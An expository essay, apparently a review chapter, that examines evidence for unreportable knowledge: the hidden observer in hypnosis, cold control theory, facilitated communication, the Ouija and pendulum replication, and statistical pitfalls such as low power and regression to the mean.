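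Even a series of well-designed tests can fail to catch a subject who works out what they measure. In 1935 the psychologist Frank Pattie suggested to a woman that she was blind in one eye. He doubted the result and kept devising tests, and she passed every one until he used a particularly obscure visual phenomenon. She then admitted that she had worked out the earlier tests. If he had stopped one test sooner, he would have had what looked like solid evidence that an eye could see without its owner being able to report it.

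### The dispute over changed instructions

Green, Page, Handley and Rasekhy (2005) combined Spanos's method of varying how the hidden observer is described with Orne's method of asking some participants to fake hypnosis. They asked about the movements people make in response to suggestion, not about pain, and one version of their instructions described the hidden observer as less aware. Because the wording affected the hidden reports, they argued that such reports come from the instructions.

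Kihlstrom and Barnier (2005), in *The hidden observer*, objected that the experimenters had not screened their subjects adequately and had departed from both Hilgard's technique and Orne's design. Screening matters because if many people in a supposedly hypnotised group barely respond, the group's average will tend to look like the simulators' average, even if the few responsive members are doing something quite different. They also noted that real subjects and simulators differed markedly under the "less aware" instruction. By Orne's logic, that difference counts against explaining the real subjects' answers by the cues alone, although it could also arise because the simulators were told to fake.

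They objected mainly to the reasoning. In hypnosis, people respond to suggestions as they interpret the wording. A hypnotised person who is told that a hidden part is less aware has received another suggestion, and may respond to it as genuinely as to the suggestion of numbness. On this argument, hidden reports would vary with the wording even if consciousness were divided, so the variation is not evidence for or against a division.

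This is a fair reply to the claim that changed wording refutes the hidden observer, but it weakens the evidence for the dissociation view. Hilgard's ratings were interesting because they seemed to show a level of pain that existed before anyone asked about it. If high hidden ratings support a division and low ones are compatible with it, the ratings are not evidence either way. Defenders cannot treat the ratings from Hilgard's laboratory as a measure of stored pain while dismissing those from Spanos's as a response to suggestion.

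An experimenter could still test for hidden knowledge by secretly changing the stimulus. Suppose a subject receives strong and weak pulses in random order and calls them all painless, so the ordinary ratings don't distinguish them (d' = 0). If hidden ratings under a neutral description do distinguish them, the subject has kept information that the ordinary report left out. If a "less aware" description lowers all the hidden ratings but the strong pulses are still rated higher than the weak ones, the wording has changed the subject's criterion but not removed the knowledge. If the hidden ratings separate the pulses no better than the ordinary ones, they give no reason to believe that anything was hidden. Defenders of hidden knowledge would have to accept that last interpretation in advance, rather than decide afterwards that the neutral description had itself acted as a suggestion.

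### An intended act with an unnoticed intention

The two views are closer than they can seem, because each combines a claim about control with a claim about awareness. Spanos held that subjects control their responses, and tended to infer that they are in some sense aware of doing so. Hilgard held that subjects are sincere when they say a response just happened, and inferred that a separate system had produced it. Dienes and Perner (2007) proposed cold control theory, which accepts that subjects are in control and sincere but rejects both inferences.

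Dienes and Perner start from a philosophical theory, associated with David Rosenthal, on which a mental state is conscious when the person has a suitable thought about being in that state. Philosophers call this a higher-order thought, or HOT, and control without one is "cold". When someone decides to raise an arm, they intend to raise it and usually also think that they intend to. According to Dienes and Perner, a hypnotised person forms the intention in the ordinary way but has an inaccurate higher-order thought that they are not intending anything, so when they raise the arm, it feels as if it went up by itself.

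The theory can account for the Spanos results. A subject who hears that the hidden part is less aware forms the intention to answer accordingly, carries it out and experiences the answer as coming from somewhere else. The theory can also account for the subjects who passed tests of honesty, because they are mistaken about their own intentions rather than lying about them. In posthypnotic amnesia, subjects might deliberately keep their attention away from the list without realizing it, and stop when they hear the cue. The words would stay in memory without any barrier around them.

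On the cold control account, the intention is therefore unconscious, but the pain or the forgotten words may not be. Someone who distracts themselves from pain may register less of it, and there need not be any full-strength pain elsewhere for a hidden observer to report. So cold control is a middle position on whether the subject is sincere, but it is closer to Spanos on hidden pain.

If hypnosis changes only awareness of intending, as cold control theory holds, it should not let people do anything they could not do deliberately. Research with simulators and motivated waking subjects fits this prediction. For example, Orne had subjects hold a kilogram weight at arm's length, and with enough encouragement and money they held it longer awake than they had under hypnosis. This is evidence against the idea that hypnosis gives people special abilities, but it does little to favour cold control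 over rival theories.

A more distinctive prediction is that people will respond better to suggestions if something disrupts the brain areas that support accurate thoughts about intentions. Dienes and Hutton (2013) applied magnetic pulses to the left side of the prefrontal cortex in 24 people of medium hypnotisability, and to a control site in a separate session. Subjects reported somewhat stronger responses to suggestion after the prefrontal stimulation. Lush, Naish and Dienes (2016) asked people to note when they first felt the intention to make a simple movement, and highly hypnotisable people reported a later time than less hypnotisable people. Both results are in the predicted direction. But the measures are self-reports, and the stimulation could have produced the first result by making people readier to describe an experience as involuntary, without changing how they control their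 actions.

The direction of cause and effect is also unsettled. According to cold control theory, people feel that their actions are involuntary because they are unaware of intending them. The International Society of Hypnosis' *hypnotic involuntariness and the classic suggestion effect* suggests nearly the reverse, that the feeling of involuntariness leads people to process suggestions with little awareness of their own thinking. Both could be true, since each would strengthen the other.

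### Memories that hypnosis added

Hypnotically refreshed memories are easier to judge than pain ratings, because nobody else can inspect a person's pain. Police forces used hypnosis in the hope that witnesses had stored details they could not recall, which was a practical application of the dissociation view.

Dywan and Bowers (1983) showed people 60 simple line drawings and asked them to recall the drawings repeatedly over a week. By the end, they had recalled about as much as they were going to on their own. The researchers then hypnotised some of them and asked everyone to try once more. Highly hypnotisable people under hypnosis added about twice as many new correct items as unhypnotised people, but also about three times as many errors, and most of the items that hypnosis added were wrong.

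The errors suggest a simpler explanation for the extra correct items than access to hidden memories. Suppose that without hypnosis, a subject adds one correct item and three wrong ones on the last attempt. If hypnosis doubles the correct items and triples the errors, the subject adds two correct and nine wrong. The subject gets one more picture right, but the share of new items that are correct falls from 25% to 18%. A person could produce this pattern without better access to memories of the drawings, either by lowering their criterion and writing down whatever comes to mind, or by imagining more vividly and mistaking the images for memories.

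Whitehouse, Dinges, Orne and Orne (1988) controlled for people's willingness to report uncertain memories by requiring hypnotised and unhypnotised people to give the same number of answers, guessing where necessary. Under this rule, hypnosis did not improve recall. It did make people more confident, and they came to regard some of their earlier guesses as memories. Greater confidence without better recall is dangerous in a witness, because juries tend to believe confident people.

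Later reviews support this reading. In 1985 an American Medical Association panel concluded that recollections obtained under hypnosis can include invented material and appear less reliable than ordinary recall. Steblay and Bothwell (1994) pooled 24 studies and found that hypnosis did not reliably improve accuracy, but that hypnotised people were more easily swayed by leading questions and more confident. According to Kihlstrom's *Martin T. Orne (1927-2000)* (2025), Orne argued that any memory recovered through hypnosis needed independent corroboration.

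The argument that the questioner creates the knowledge does not apply to the reversal of posthypnotic amnesia, because subjects had certainly learned the words. But a hypnotist who asks a witness to look again at a half-seen number plate may be asking for details the witness never stored, and the witness feels obliged to supply something. A questioner can create false content most easily when there is little true content to recover. The same risk arises when a prompt suggests an answer to a language model.

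### Words that came from the helper

In facilitated communication, a helper called a facilitator supports the hand, wrist or arm of a disabled person who speaks little or not at all, while the person points to letters or types. The method spread widely in the early 1990s, especially among people working with autistic children and adults. Many people thought to have severe intellectual disabilities began to type fluent sentences. Supporters concluded that these people had always been intelligent and literate and had lacked only a means of expression. In the terms used for hypnosis, they took the typing to be another response that expressed knowledge speech could not. Some of the messages accused relatives of sexual abuse, so it mattered a great deal who was writing them.

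Wheeler, Jacobson, Paglieri and Schwartz (1993) tested this with 12 autistic people and nine facilitators at a residential centre in New York State, in pairs that appeared to be communicating successfully. Each autistic person looked at a picture of a familiar object and was asked to type its name. A screen kept the typist and the facilitator from seeing each other's pictures. Sometimes the two saw the same picture, sometimes different ones, and sometimes the facilitator saw none.

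If the disabled person was the author, the typed word should have matched their own picture, whatever the facilitator saw. None of the 12 named their picture correctly unless the facilitator had seen the same one. When the pictures differed, the recognisable answers named the facilitator's picture. Anxiety or unwillingness to cooperate could explain a blank or nonsensical answer, but not the name of an object that only the facilitator had seen.

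Supporters objected that testing is stressful and shows a lack of trust, which could prevent people from performing. That might explain missing answers, but it cannot explain why answers matched the facilitator's picture when the person had been shown a different one. It is also hard to see why the stress would disappear whenever both had the same picture.

Other groups repeated such tests with the same result. Mostert (2001) reviewed the research published since 1995 and found that studies with good controls gave no support to the method, while most of the favourable studies lacked such controls. Schlosser and colleagues (2014) concluded from a systematic review that the facilitators had written the messages. Hemsley and colleagues (2018) searched the later literature and found no new evidence that disabled people had written them. These findings do not establish how much any of the disabled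 people understood. Some may have known a great deal, but the typing could not be used to find out.

The facilitators were sincere. Many had felt the other person's hand lead theirs and were shocked by their results. Orne had described a similar case, that of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The horse convinced many scientists before the psychologist Oskar Pfungst worked out that its trainer was unknowingly giving it the answers. It kept tapping while he looked expectantly at its hoof and stopped when he looked away.

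Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow (2003) reproduced the facilitators' mistake with ordinary students. Each student placed their fingers on a partner's and heard yes-or-no questions. The student was told to sense the partner's answer and help press the key. The partner worked for the experimenters and had not heard the questions. The students still answered easy questions correctly far more often than chance would predict, and they credited the partner with a good part of the answers. They had used their own knowledge to choose the correct keys without noticing that they were the ones answering.

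## Whether involuntary movement reveals more than a guess: the Ouija experiment and its replication

The students who answered questions through a partner's finger could have given the same answers aloud. It would be more surprising if a movement could reveal facts that a person cannot express in any other way.

An ideomotor action is a small movement that people produce by thinking of it, without feeling that they made it. The physiologist William Carpenter introduced the term in 1852, and researchers use the concept to explain dowsing, table turning and the Ouija board. On a Ouija board, players rest their fingers on a pointer called a planchette, which slides to letters or the words "yes" and "no". Players often think someone else is pushing it.

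Some therapists rely on such movements. In 1954 Leslie LeCron recommended suggesting to hypnotised patients that their fingers would move by themselves to signal "yes", "no", "I don't know" or "I don't want to answer". A therapist could then narrow down the cause of a problem one question at a time. Moga and Dienes (2021), in *Expressing unconscious general knowledge using Chevreul's pendulum*, give a reason to doubt that such movements reveal more than a guess would. Unconscious knowledge, for instance of the rules of an artificial grammar people have practised, usually shows up when they have to guess.

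### The Ouija experiment

Gauchou, Rensink and Fels (2012), in *Expression of nonconscious knowledge via ideomotor actions*, reported that involuntary movement can reveal more than a guess. They recruited 27 students who had never used a Ouija board. Each student first answered 80 yes-or-no general knowledge questions on a computer, such as whether Buenos Aires is the capital of Brazil, and after each answer marked it as known or guessed. Students were told to mark "guessed" only when they had absolutely no idea.

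Each student then sat across a Ouija board from someone who seemed to be another volunteer but was working for the experimenters. The two put their forefingers on the planchette and practised with easy questions, such as whether it was Monday. Both then put on blindfolds, but once the student could not see, the partner took hers off and did not touch the planchette again. The experimenter read out each question, placed the student's fingers on the planchette and waited for it to reach "yes" or "no", which sometimes took several minutes. The students were told to follow the planchette without steering it, and to nod if they felt responsible for a movement.

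Students answered 16 questions this way, eight from the first list and eight new. Afterwards, they answered the new questions on the computer, again marking each answer as known or guessed.

The students seem to have sincerely believed that they were not moving the planchette. Five nodded, once or twice each, and later explained that a tired muscle had jerked the planchette. All were surprised to learn that they had been alone on the board. Several had suspected their partner of pushing because the planchette moved so well.

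Gauchou and colleagues left out six students. Two pressed too hard for the planchette to move, two moved it only along the line midway between the answers, and one got the same answer every time. The sixth worked out that his thoughts could influence the planchette and spent the trials concentrating on its direction.

Among the remaining 21 students, planchette answers were right on 65% of the questions marked as guesses, while ordinary answers to the same questions were right 50% of the time. On questions marked as known, planchette answers were right about 6 percentage points less often than ordinary answers, a difference within chance. The effect of using the planchette differed between guessed and known questions (interaction F(1,20) = 22.95). If there were no such difference, a result at least this large would occur less than once in a thousand experiments.

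A strict criterion cannot easily explain a gain of this size. Someone who favours neither yes nor no answers a proportion Φ(d'/2) of questions correctly, so 65% correct corresponds to a d' of about 0.77 and 50% to a d' of zero. The students had to answer every question in both conditions, so weak knowledge should have improved their ordinary guesses too.

### The argument for two sources of knowledge

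Gauchou and colleagues considered the simpler explanation that both kinds of answer draw on the same knowledge, but that planchette answers require less of it. They rejected it because the two kinds of answer did not match often enough. The planchette answer matched the student's ordinary answer about 78% of the time on known questions and about 45% of the time on guessed questions, which is close to the rate expected if the two answers were unrelated.

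They proposed that two systems draw on partly separate information. One produces deliberate answers, and the other, an unconscious "inner zombie", acts mainly through movement. A strong conscious belief can override the unconscious one, which would explain why the planchette usually repeated students' confident mistakes. When students think they are guessing, they have no strong belief to override it.

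The low agreement on guesses is weaker evidence for a separate store of knowledge than the researchers suggest. They thought such low agreement unlikely if both answers came from one source, however little information that source held. But if the source held none, both answers would be like coin tosses, which agree half the time. On known questions, unsteady hands could explain some of the disagreement, although the researchers doubted that this explained all of it. The case for a separate store therefore depends on the planchette being more accurate than a guess.

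### The pendulum replication

Moga and Dienes tested this with Chevreul's pendulum, a weight on a string that magnifies small movements of the hand. They recruited 28 students at the University of Sussex and analysed 27, leaving out one whose pendulum did not move. The pendulum needs no partner, and the students did not wear blindfolds.

Each student answered 74 questions on a computer and rated each answer as certain, somewhat confident, or no better than a coin flip. The experimenter then asked easy questions to learn which way the student's pendulum swung for yes and for no, continuing until it swung as expected at least four times in a row. The student used the pendulum to answer 12 questions from the first list and 12 new ones, then answered the new ones on the computer.

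Moga and Dienes compared the results using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Here, the first hypothesis was that the pendulum had an advantage, whose likely size was based on the 15-point advantage in the Ouija experiment. The second was that it had none. A factor above 3 counts as moderate evidence for an advantage, and one below a third as moderate evidence against.

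For coin-flip guesses, the Bayes factor was 0.36, meaning the data were nearly three times as probable if the pendulum made no difference. This was just short of the threshold for evidence against an advantage. Accuracy on these guesses was 51%, averaged across pendulum and ordinary answers. When the researchers combined the guesses with answers held with some confidence, the pendulum was right 53% of the time and ordinary answers 54%, with a factor of 0.20. The strong interaction from the Ouija experiment did not appear, and its factor was 0.16.

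They combined the two lower ratings because students in the Ouija experiment had only two labels and might have marked any answer they were unsure of as a guess. But those students were told to mark an answer as a guess only if they had no idea, so the coin-flip answers are the closer match. For those answers, the replication provides some evidence against an advantage for involuntary movement but doesn't rule out a small one.

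FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, keeps an atlas of replications. Its entry for *Expression of nonconscious knowledge via ideomotor actions* lists the pendulum experiment as the only attempt to replicate the Ouija result and records it as failed. The atlas may not include every attempt.

### Why the results might differ

Moga and Dienes suspect that the experimenter in the Ouija study gave answers away. The experimenter read out the questions, placed the students' fingers on the planchette, and may have known the right answers. A slight push or a change in tone could have guided the students, as happened when facilitators unknowingly typed for disabled people.

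The planchette's steady movement in the Ouija sessions fits this suggestion. It never changed course once it had started, except with the student who concentrated on its direction. The answer was therefore determined by the time the movement began, and the experimenter had handled the student's fingers shortly before. But a student who had unconsciously settled on an answer while listening to the question would also have moved the planchette in a steady direction.

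If answers had leaked to the students, some of their confident mistakes should have been corrected too, yet the planchette repeated about two-thirds of them. But a firm belief might have outweighed a faint cue, just as Gauchou and colleagues think it overrides unconscious knowledge. The two explanations predict much the same results, so the data cannot separate them. Playing recorded questions through headphones could rule out leaks, because the person placing the fingers would not know which question the student heard.

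The replication also left room for leaks, because the experimenter read the questions aloud and judged when the pendulum had swung clearly enough to count as an answer. If tone of voice or generous judging could produce a 15-point gain, the replication should have shown some of it. So if a leak explains the Ouija result, it more likely came through touch, although experimenters may also differ in how much they give away.

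The Ouija procedure was also much slower, with sessions of two hours compared with less than one hour for the pendulum. A student who spends minutes on a question may remember something that does not come to mind at once. If that explains the gain, someone who waited as long before clicking an answer should gain as much.

Students in the Ouija experiment also believed that another person was moving the planchette with them, which may have weakened their sense that they were the ones answering. Feeling less responsible for an answer could make it easier to admit something embarrassing, but it is less clear why it would help anyone remember a fact, such as which city hosted the Olympics.

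Alternatively, the Sussex students may have had no hidden knowledge of the questions they guessed on, in which case no method could have revealed any. An experiment could avoid this problem by first teaching people a set of facts, as in the studies of posthypnotic amnesia, and then testing them on the ones they later say they have forgotten.

Neither experiment tests the finger signals that therapists use. Moga and Dienes distinguish the slight muscle activity that swings a pendulum from the lifting of a finger in response to a suggestion. They explain the finger movement by cold control, in which a person intends an action without being aware of the intention. A hypnotised patient could hide a fact and later reveal it through such a movement, since the same person would control both the hiding and the revealing. But they warn therapists not to assume that an involuntary movement reveals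 any special knowledge.

### How the choice of questions affects the comparison

Neither team discusses a problem with how both experiments selected their questions. For each student, Gauchou and colleagues chose the eight repeated questions by drawing one from every combination of three features: whether the correct answer was yes or no, whether the student had marked the answer as known or guessed, and whether the student had been right or wrong. The eight questions therefore included four guesses, two right and two wrong, so ordinary accuracy on these guesses was always 50%, however well the student had guessed across the whole list.

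Suppose a student's guesses are right 58% of the time. The experimenters pick two right guesses and two wrong ones, and the student answers those questions again. If the new answers do not depend on the old ones, 58% of them will be right on average. Accuracy will appear to have risen by 8 points, from 50% to 58%, whether the student gave the new answers with a planchette, a pendulum or a mouse.

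The apparent gain would be smaller if students tended to repeat their earlier answers, and would disappear if they always did. But in the Ouija experiment, the answers students gave with the planchette to questions they had guessed on were nearly unrelated to their ordinary answers, so most of the 8 points would remain.

This also weakens Gauchou and colleagues' reply to the objection that students might have marked some answers as guesses when they had a little knowledge. The researchers argue that ordinary guesses should then have beaten chance, whereas they were 49.8% accurate. But the selection of questions had already determined much of that figure.

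The eight new questions avoid the problem, because every student received the same ones and answered them by planchette first. The paper does not give the percentage of correct answers for these questions separately, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. Guesses were right 49.8% of the time overall and exactly 50% of the time on the repeated questions, so they must have been close to 50% on the new ones. Based on the published averages, about 67% of the planchette answers to the new questions were correct.

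So the selection of questions does not explain the Ouija result. The half of the experiment unaffected by that selection seems to show an advantage of about 17 points. But this half contains few answers. If students marked half of the new questions as guesses, there were only 84 guesses, and a percentage based on 84 answers can easily be five or six points off by chance. The students' true guessing accuracy could have been 58% even if they scored 50%. Reporting the accuracy of every guess on the original list of 80 would give a much better estimate.

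Moga and Dienes selected their repeated questions in the same way. The average student guessed on 6.7 of the 24 questions, about four of them from the selected set. If students were guessing better than chance, this selection would have made the pendulum look better than it was, yet the pendulum still showed no advantage. The flaw therefore makes the Ouija result less convincing and the failure to replicate it slightly more convincing.

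The Ouija paper also reports inconsistent figures. To check whether seeing a question earlier had helped, the researchers compared planchette accuracy on repeated questions (59.3%) with accuracy on new ones (66.5%). They reported t(20) = 2.1 and p = .278, but that t gives a p of about .049, so at least one of them is wrong. If the t is correct, accuracy was significantly higher on the new questions. Their conclusion that earlier exposure did not help would still stand, because a benefit would have raised accuracy on the repeated questions.

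The reported planchette accuracy of 65% is also hard to reconcile with the agreement scores. According to those scores, planchette answers were correct about 55% of the time when the ordinary guess was right and about 65% of the time when it was wrong. Half of the ordinary guesses were right, so overall planchette accuracy should have been about 60%. The gap could come from averaging over students who made different numbers of guesses.

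### Other comparisons between ways of answering

*Ask the Pendulum* (Olson, Jeyanesan and Raz, 2017) compared spoken and pendulum answers on a task where the researchers controlled what people saw. Participants watched a rapid stream of numbers and punctuation marks, each on screen for 33 milliseconds, and had to say whether it had contained a letter. On other trials, they silently asked a pendulum the question and read its answer. The experimenter told them that pendulums can reveal implicit knowledge, which gave them a reason to expect the pendulum to do well.

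Under rules published in advance, the researchers excluded 17 of the 80 participants for giving the same answer on more than 80% of the trials in at least one condition. Spoken answers were slightly more accurate than pendulum answers, though the difference did not meet the strict threshold the researchers had set. Pendulum answers were no more accurate than spoken ones even on trials where people said they were uncertain. In a second study, the researchers shortened the display of each character to 17 milliseconds to make people guess more. Accuracy fell to chance for both kinds of answer, so that study could have revealed hidden knowledge only if the pendulum answers had reflected something entirely absent from the spoken ones.

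| Experiment | People analysed | Answers compared | Correct by movement | Correct by ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauchou and colleagues | 21 | General knowledge, guesses | 65% | 50% |
| Moga and Dienes | 27 | General knowledge, low confidence | 53% | 54% |
| Olson and colleagues, first study | 63 | Letter detection, all trials | 53% | 57% |
| Olson and colleagues, second study | 34 | Faster letter detection, all trials | 50% | 51% |

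When people answered aloud, they leaned towards saying that no letter had appeared, but with the pendulum this bias almost disappeared. In the first study, the averages imply that people detected about 52% of the letters by pendulum and 47% by speech, even though their sensitivity was lower with the pendulum. The trials without a letter show that people detected more letters by pendulum only because they were readier to answer yes. A researcher who looked only at trials containing a letter might wrongly conclude that the pendulum had revealed letters people had seen without knowing it.

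Some people might still be unusually accurate with a pendulum. In the first study, participants who described themselves as sensitive to faint sensations gave more accurate answers with it. Olson and colleagues did not find this in the second study, which had fewer participants and where accuracy was at chance.

An experiment by the psychologist Anthony Marcel (1993) seemed to show that the choice of response matters a great deal. People had to detect a faint change in brightness and answered each time with a blink, a finger press and a spoken word. Hulme, Roulston and Overgaard (2023), in *Does report modality modulate psychophysical sensitivity?*, give his figures for sensitivity (d') as 0.91 for blinks, 0.85 for finger presses and 0.18 for speech. When Marcel told people to guess, the values rose to 2.07, 1.76 and 1.52. Telling people to guess therefore helped more than changing how they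 responded, and even a spoken guess was far more sensitive than a blink meant as a report of what the person had seen.

Marcel reported no significance tests, and the information needed to run them could not be recovered by Hulme and colleagues. Hulme and colleagues tested nine people who reported a brief flash either by pressing a key or by moving their eyes. Sensitivity was similar for both methods, but the evidence that it did not differ was weak. People also detected about 90% of the flashes, so the experiment had little chance of revealing knowledge they could not report.

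They also reanalysed a partial replication by Overgaard and Sørensen (2004), *Introspection distinct from first-order experiences*. In its two experiments, people responded by blinking or pressing a button, and were told which to use either before or after the stimulus appeared. Judging by the individual scores that Hulme and colleagues print, average d' was 0.76 higher for blinks in one of the four conditions, 0.45 lower in another, and nearly the same for both responses in the other two. If blinks gave access to information that button presses did not, d' should have been consistently higher for blinks.

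Overgaard and Sørensen suggest a different way to understand Marcel's results. A person can attend to an object or to their own experience of it, and they call the second introspection. Someone who is told to guess can answer from the object without introspecting first. Gauchou and colleagues raise the possibility that students did worse with ordinary guesses than with the planchette because they introspected before guessing. In that case, people might do as well with a mouse if they answered without first asking themselves whether they knew.

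*How to Evaluate the Unity Thesis*, a philosophy chapter, describes unpublished experiments in which people saw rows of five letters in quick succession and pressed one key if a particular letter was present and another if it was not. When the experimenter urged them to go as fast as possible, they tended to press the correct key for a letter they had barely had a chance to see, and then apologised for making a mistake. The chapter does not report how often they apologised after pressing the wrong key, so the apologies may reflect general doubt about hurried answers. But people pressed the keys deliberately and knew they were doing so. If the presses did express something that people then denied seeing, answering quickly was enough to bring it out, without any feeling that the hand was moving by itself.

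## What small and unreplicated studies can show

The Ouija and pendulum experiments gave conflicting results on whether involuntary movement is more accurate than guessing, and each analysed data from fewer than 30 people. Small samples are a problem throughout psychology, but especially here, because showing that people have knowledge they cannot report requires both an indirect measure that detects the knowledge and a direct report that does not. A small study can easily miss knowledge that people could have reported, and the researcher may then mistake this for evidence that they could not report it.

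### How many people a test needs

Suppose each person guesses the answers to eight questions, once by movement and once in the ordinary way, and each guess is as random as a coin toss. The proportion correct over eight guesses has a variance of 0.25/8, or about 0.031. The difference between the two proportions has twice that variance, 0.0625, so its standard deviation is 0.25, or 25 percentage points. A person with no hidden knowledge could easily score 25 points better or worse by movement than in the ordinary way.

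Averaging over n people reduces this noise to 25/√n points, a figure called the standard error. By convention, researchers call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Here that means an average difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. Power is the probability of getting a significant result when the effect is real. For 80% power, the true advantage must lie another 0.84 standard errors above the cutoff, which makes 2.80 in all. Setting the advantage equal to 2.80 × 25/√n and solving for n gives:

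n = (70 / advantage in points)²

Detecting an advantage of 15 points therefore takes about 22 people, and detecting one of 5 points takes about 196. These numbers are slightly too low, because the calculation assumes that everyone benefits equally from answering by movement. If the advantage varied between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting an average advantage of 5 points would take about 227 people.

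Gauchou and colleagues analysed data from 21 people. If each person guessed on eight questions, the standard error is about 5.5 percentage points, so a difference must reach 10.7 points to be significant. If the true advantage is 5 points, a study of that size can find a significant advantage only if its estimate is at least twice the true one.

| True advantage | People needed for 80% power | Chance of significance with 21 people | Average significant result with 21 people |
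|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 22 | 79% | 17 points |
| 10 points | 49 | 45% | 15 points |
| 5 points | 196 | 15% | 13.5 points |

The last column includes only results in the right direction. Its values hardly change as the true advantage falls from 15 points to 5, so if researchers publish only significant results, readers will see an advantage of about 15 points in each case. With 196 people, the cutoff drops to 3.5 points, and a true advantage of 5 points would appear as 5.6 on average.

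None of this shows that the true Ouija advantage was 5 points. If it was, a study of this size would find an advantage of 15 points or more only about 3% of the time. But anyone planning a replication should allow for an effect well below the published one.

### When a test of awareness finds nothing

Many claims of unconscious knowledge depend on a direct test in which researchers ask people whether they recognise some material. If the score is not significantly above chance, the researchers conclude that people were unaware of the material. But such a score could result either from chance or from real awareness that the test was too weak to detect.

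Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, examined this problem in research on contextual cuing. In these experiments, people search for a letter T among Ls. Some arrangements of letters repeat, and people gradually come to find the T faster in those than in new ones. In a typical awareness test, they then see old and new arrangements and say which they have seen before. Of 181 such tests in 73 articles, 78.5% gave a non-significant result, which researchers usually took to mean that the learning was unconscious.

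If nobody had been aware of anything, about 5% of the tests should have been significant by chance, but 21.5% were. Vadillo and colleagues could calculate the effect size for 96 tests, in which people scored an average of 0.31 standard deviations above chance (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.37). The tests that were not significant on their own still averaged 0.16 (0.10 to 0.22), so even they showed some awareness when combined.

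The median sample was 16 people, which gives about a 21% chance of detecting an effect of 0.31. That is very close to the share of tests that did detect one. A study would need 84 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. More questions would also help. In one experiment, a score that was not significant after 24 trials became significant after 96.

Vadillo and colleagues argue that people can become much faster at searching while showing little awareness of what they learned, even if the learning is conscious, because speed is measured much more precisely than awareness. Researchers usually time people on more than 500 searches but ask them about only a few dozen arrangements. Vadillo and colleagues simulated people who recognised two of the 12 repeated arrangements perfectly and guessed on the rest. Recognition was only 0.44 standard deviations above chance, although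 the simulated people were aware of everything they had learned.

The pooled figure of 0.31 may be too high, because many articles left out the exact statistics for non-significant tests. An average above chance also does not mean that every participant was aware. Vadillo and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor for each test, and most of these factors favoured no awareness, though none did so strongly. Some of the learning may well have been unconscious, but these tests were too weak to establish that.

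Some researchers instead test whether people with more awareness also show a larger indirect effect, and treat a non-significant correlation as a sign that awareness and the effect are separate. This again mistakes a non-significant result for evidence of no relationship. For one such correlation, Vadillo and colleagues calculated a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.62, which is compatible with either a strong link or none.

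### Choosing the people who seemed unaware

When a group turns out to have some awareness, a researcher may set aside the people who scored above chance and analyse only the rest. If those people still show the indirect effect, it seems they must have knowledge they are not aware of. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, explains why this reasoning fails. He simulated 200 people, each with a single amount of knowledge, S, which averaged 1 and had a standard deviation of 1. Both measures drew on it:

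indirect effect in milliseconds = 100 × S + 30 × noise

awareness score = 0.3 × S + noise

Shanks drew the noise separately for each measure, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A score of zero on either measure meant chance performance. The simulation contained no unconscious knowledge, since S was the only knowledge anyone had and it fed into both measures. The average indirect effect was 101 milliseconds. Shanks then kept only the simulated people whose awareness score was zero or less, and their indirect effect still averaged 64 milliseconds (95% confidence interval 43 to 85).

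This happens because the awareness score is mostly noise. People who score below zero know slightly less than average, but most of them scored low mainly because of bad luck. That bad luck doesn't affect the other measure, so the indirect effect shows the knowledge they have. According to the equations, the real awareness of the selected people averages about 0.21, compared with 0.30 for everyone. If they took the awareness test again, they would score above chance as a group.

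Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When two measures have a correlation of r, people who are a given number of standard deviations from the average on one will be, on average, only r times as far from the average on the other. In the simulation r was 0.28, so people 1.3 standard deviations below average in awareness should be only about 0.36 below average in the indirect effect. A less reliable awareness test makes the illusion larger. If a researcher sorted people by tossing a coin, the half labelled "unaware" would show the whole indirect effect.

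Shanks applies this to a much-cited study by Clark and Squire, in which people learned to blink at a sound that came before a puff of air to the eye. Clark and Squire classed people as unaware if they correctly answered no more than 12 of 17 questions about the sequence. These people learned to blink when the sound overlapped with the puff but not when there was a gap between them. The correlation between blinking and awareness was near zero with an overlap and about 0.7 with a gap, so regression to the mean predicts the same pattern. Shanks concedes that regression to the mean does not explain why the correlations differed.

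He also simulated a group in which half the people really were unaware. Selecting the low scorers again produced an indirect effect without awareness, and this time the conclusion was correct. But a researcher who saw only the results could not tell which kind of group they came from.

Selection can also apply to single trials, and Shanks lists Peirce and Jastrow's weight experiments among the early examples. Peirce was right 62% of the time when he rated his confidence as zero, but he may have given some of those ratings carelessly on trials where he did feel a difference. If he was right 80% of the time on such trials and at chance on the others, 40% of his zero ratings would have to have been careless to produce the 62%. That seems too many for carelessness to explain the whole result, though it could explain part of it.

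The evidence for posthypnotic amnesia is stronger. In the 1980 experiment with 488 students, the researchers identified the amnesic students by their low recall on the first test, so their recall would tend to rise on the next test through regression to the mean alone. But the students took a second test before the cue that lifted the amnesia, and much of that rise should have happened by then. The further rise after the cue is therefore much harder to explain by regression.

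Defenders of unconscious processing accept the problem but not Shanks's correction. *Progressing, not regressing* proposes a different statistical test. The test kept false positives at the conventional 5% in simulations that varied the number of trials, the number of truly unaware people and the relation between awareness and the indirect effect. The paper also argues that Shanks's correction checks whether the relation between the two measures departs from a straight line, rather than whether anyone has unconscious knowledge. If the new test works as well on real data as in the simulations, researchers could study people who seem unaware without being misled by those who scored low on awareness by chance.

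### Putting both measures on one scale

A researcher can go wrong by comparing a score with an average, even with large samples and no selection. Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming*, illustrate this with birth weights. Girls weigh slightly less than boys at birth. Someone guessing a baby's sex from its weight alone will be right about 55% of the time (d' = 0.25). This guessing is the direct task, and performance on it is close to chance.

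In the indirect task, the same person reads out the weights, and the experimenter averages them for 3,000 girls and 3,000 boys. The two averages differ by 0.25 standard deviations, which is nearly ten times the standard error of the difference (√(2/3000), or about 0.026) and therefore highly significant. The person used the same weights in both tasks, but the experimenter judged the guesses one baby at a time and the readings by an average over thousands. An experimenter who overlooked this could mistakenly conclude that the person showed knowledge of the babies' sex in the readings that was missing from the guesses.

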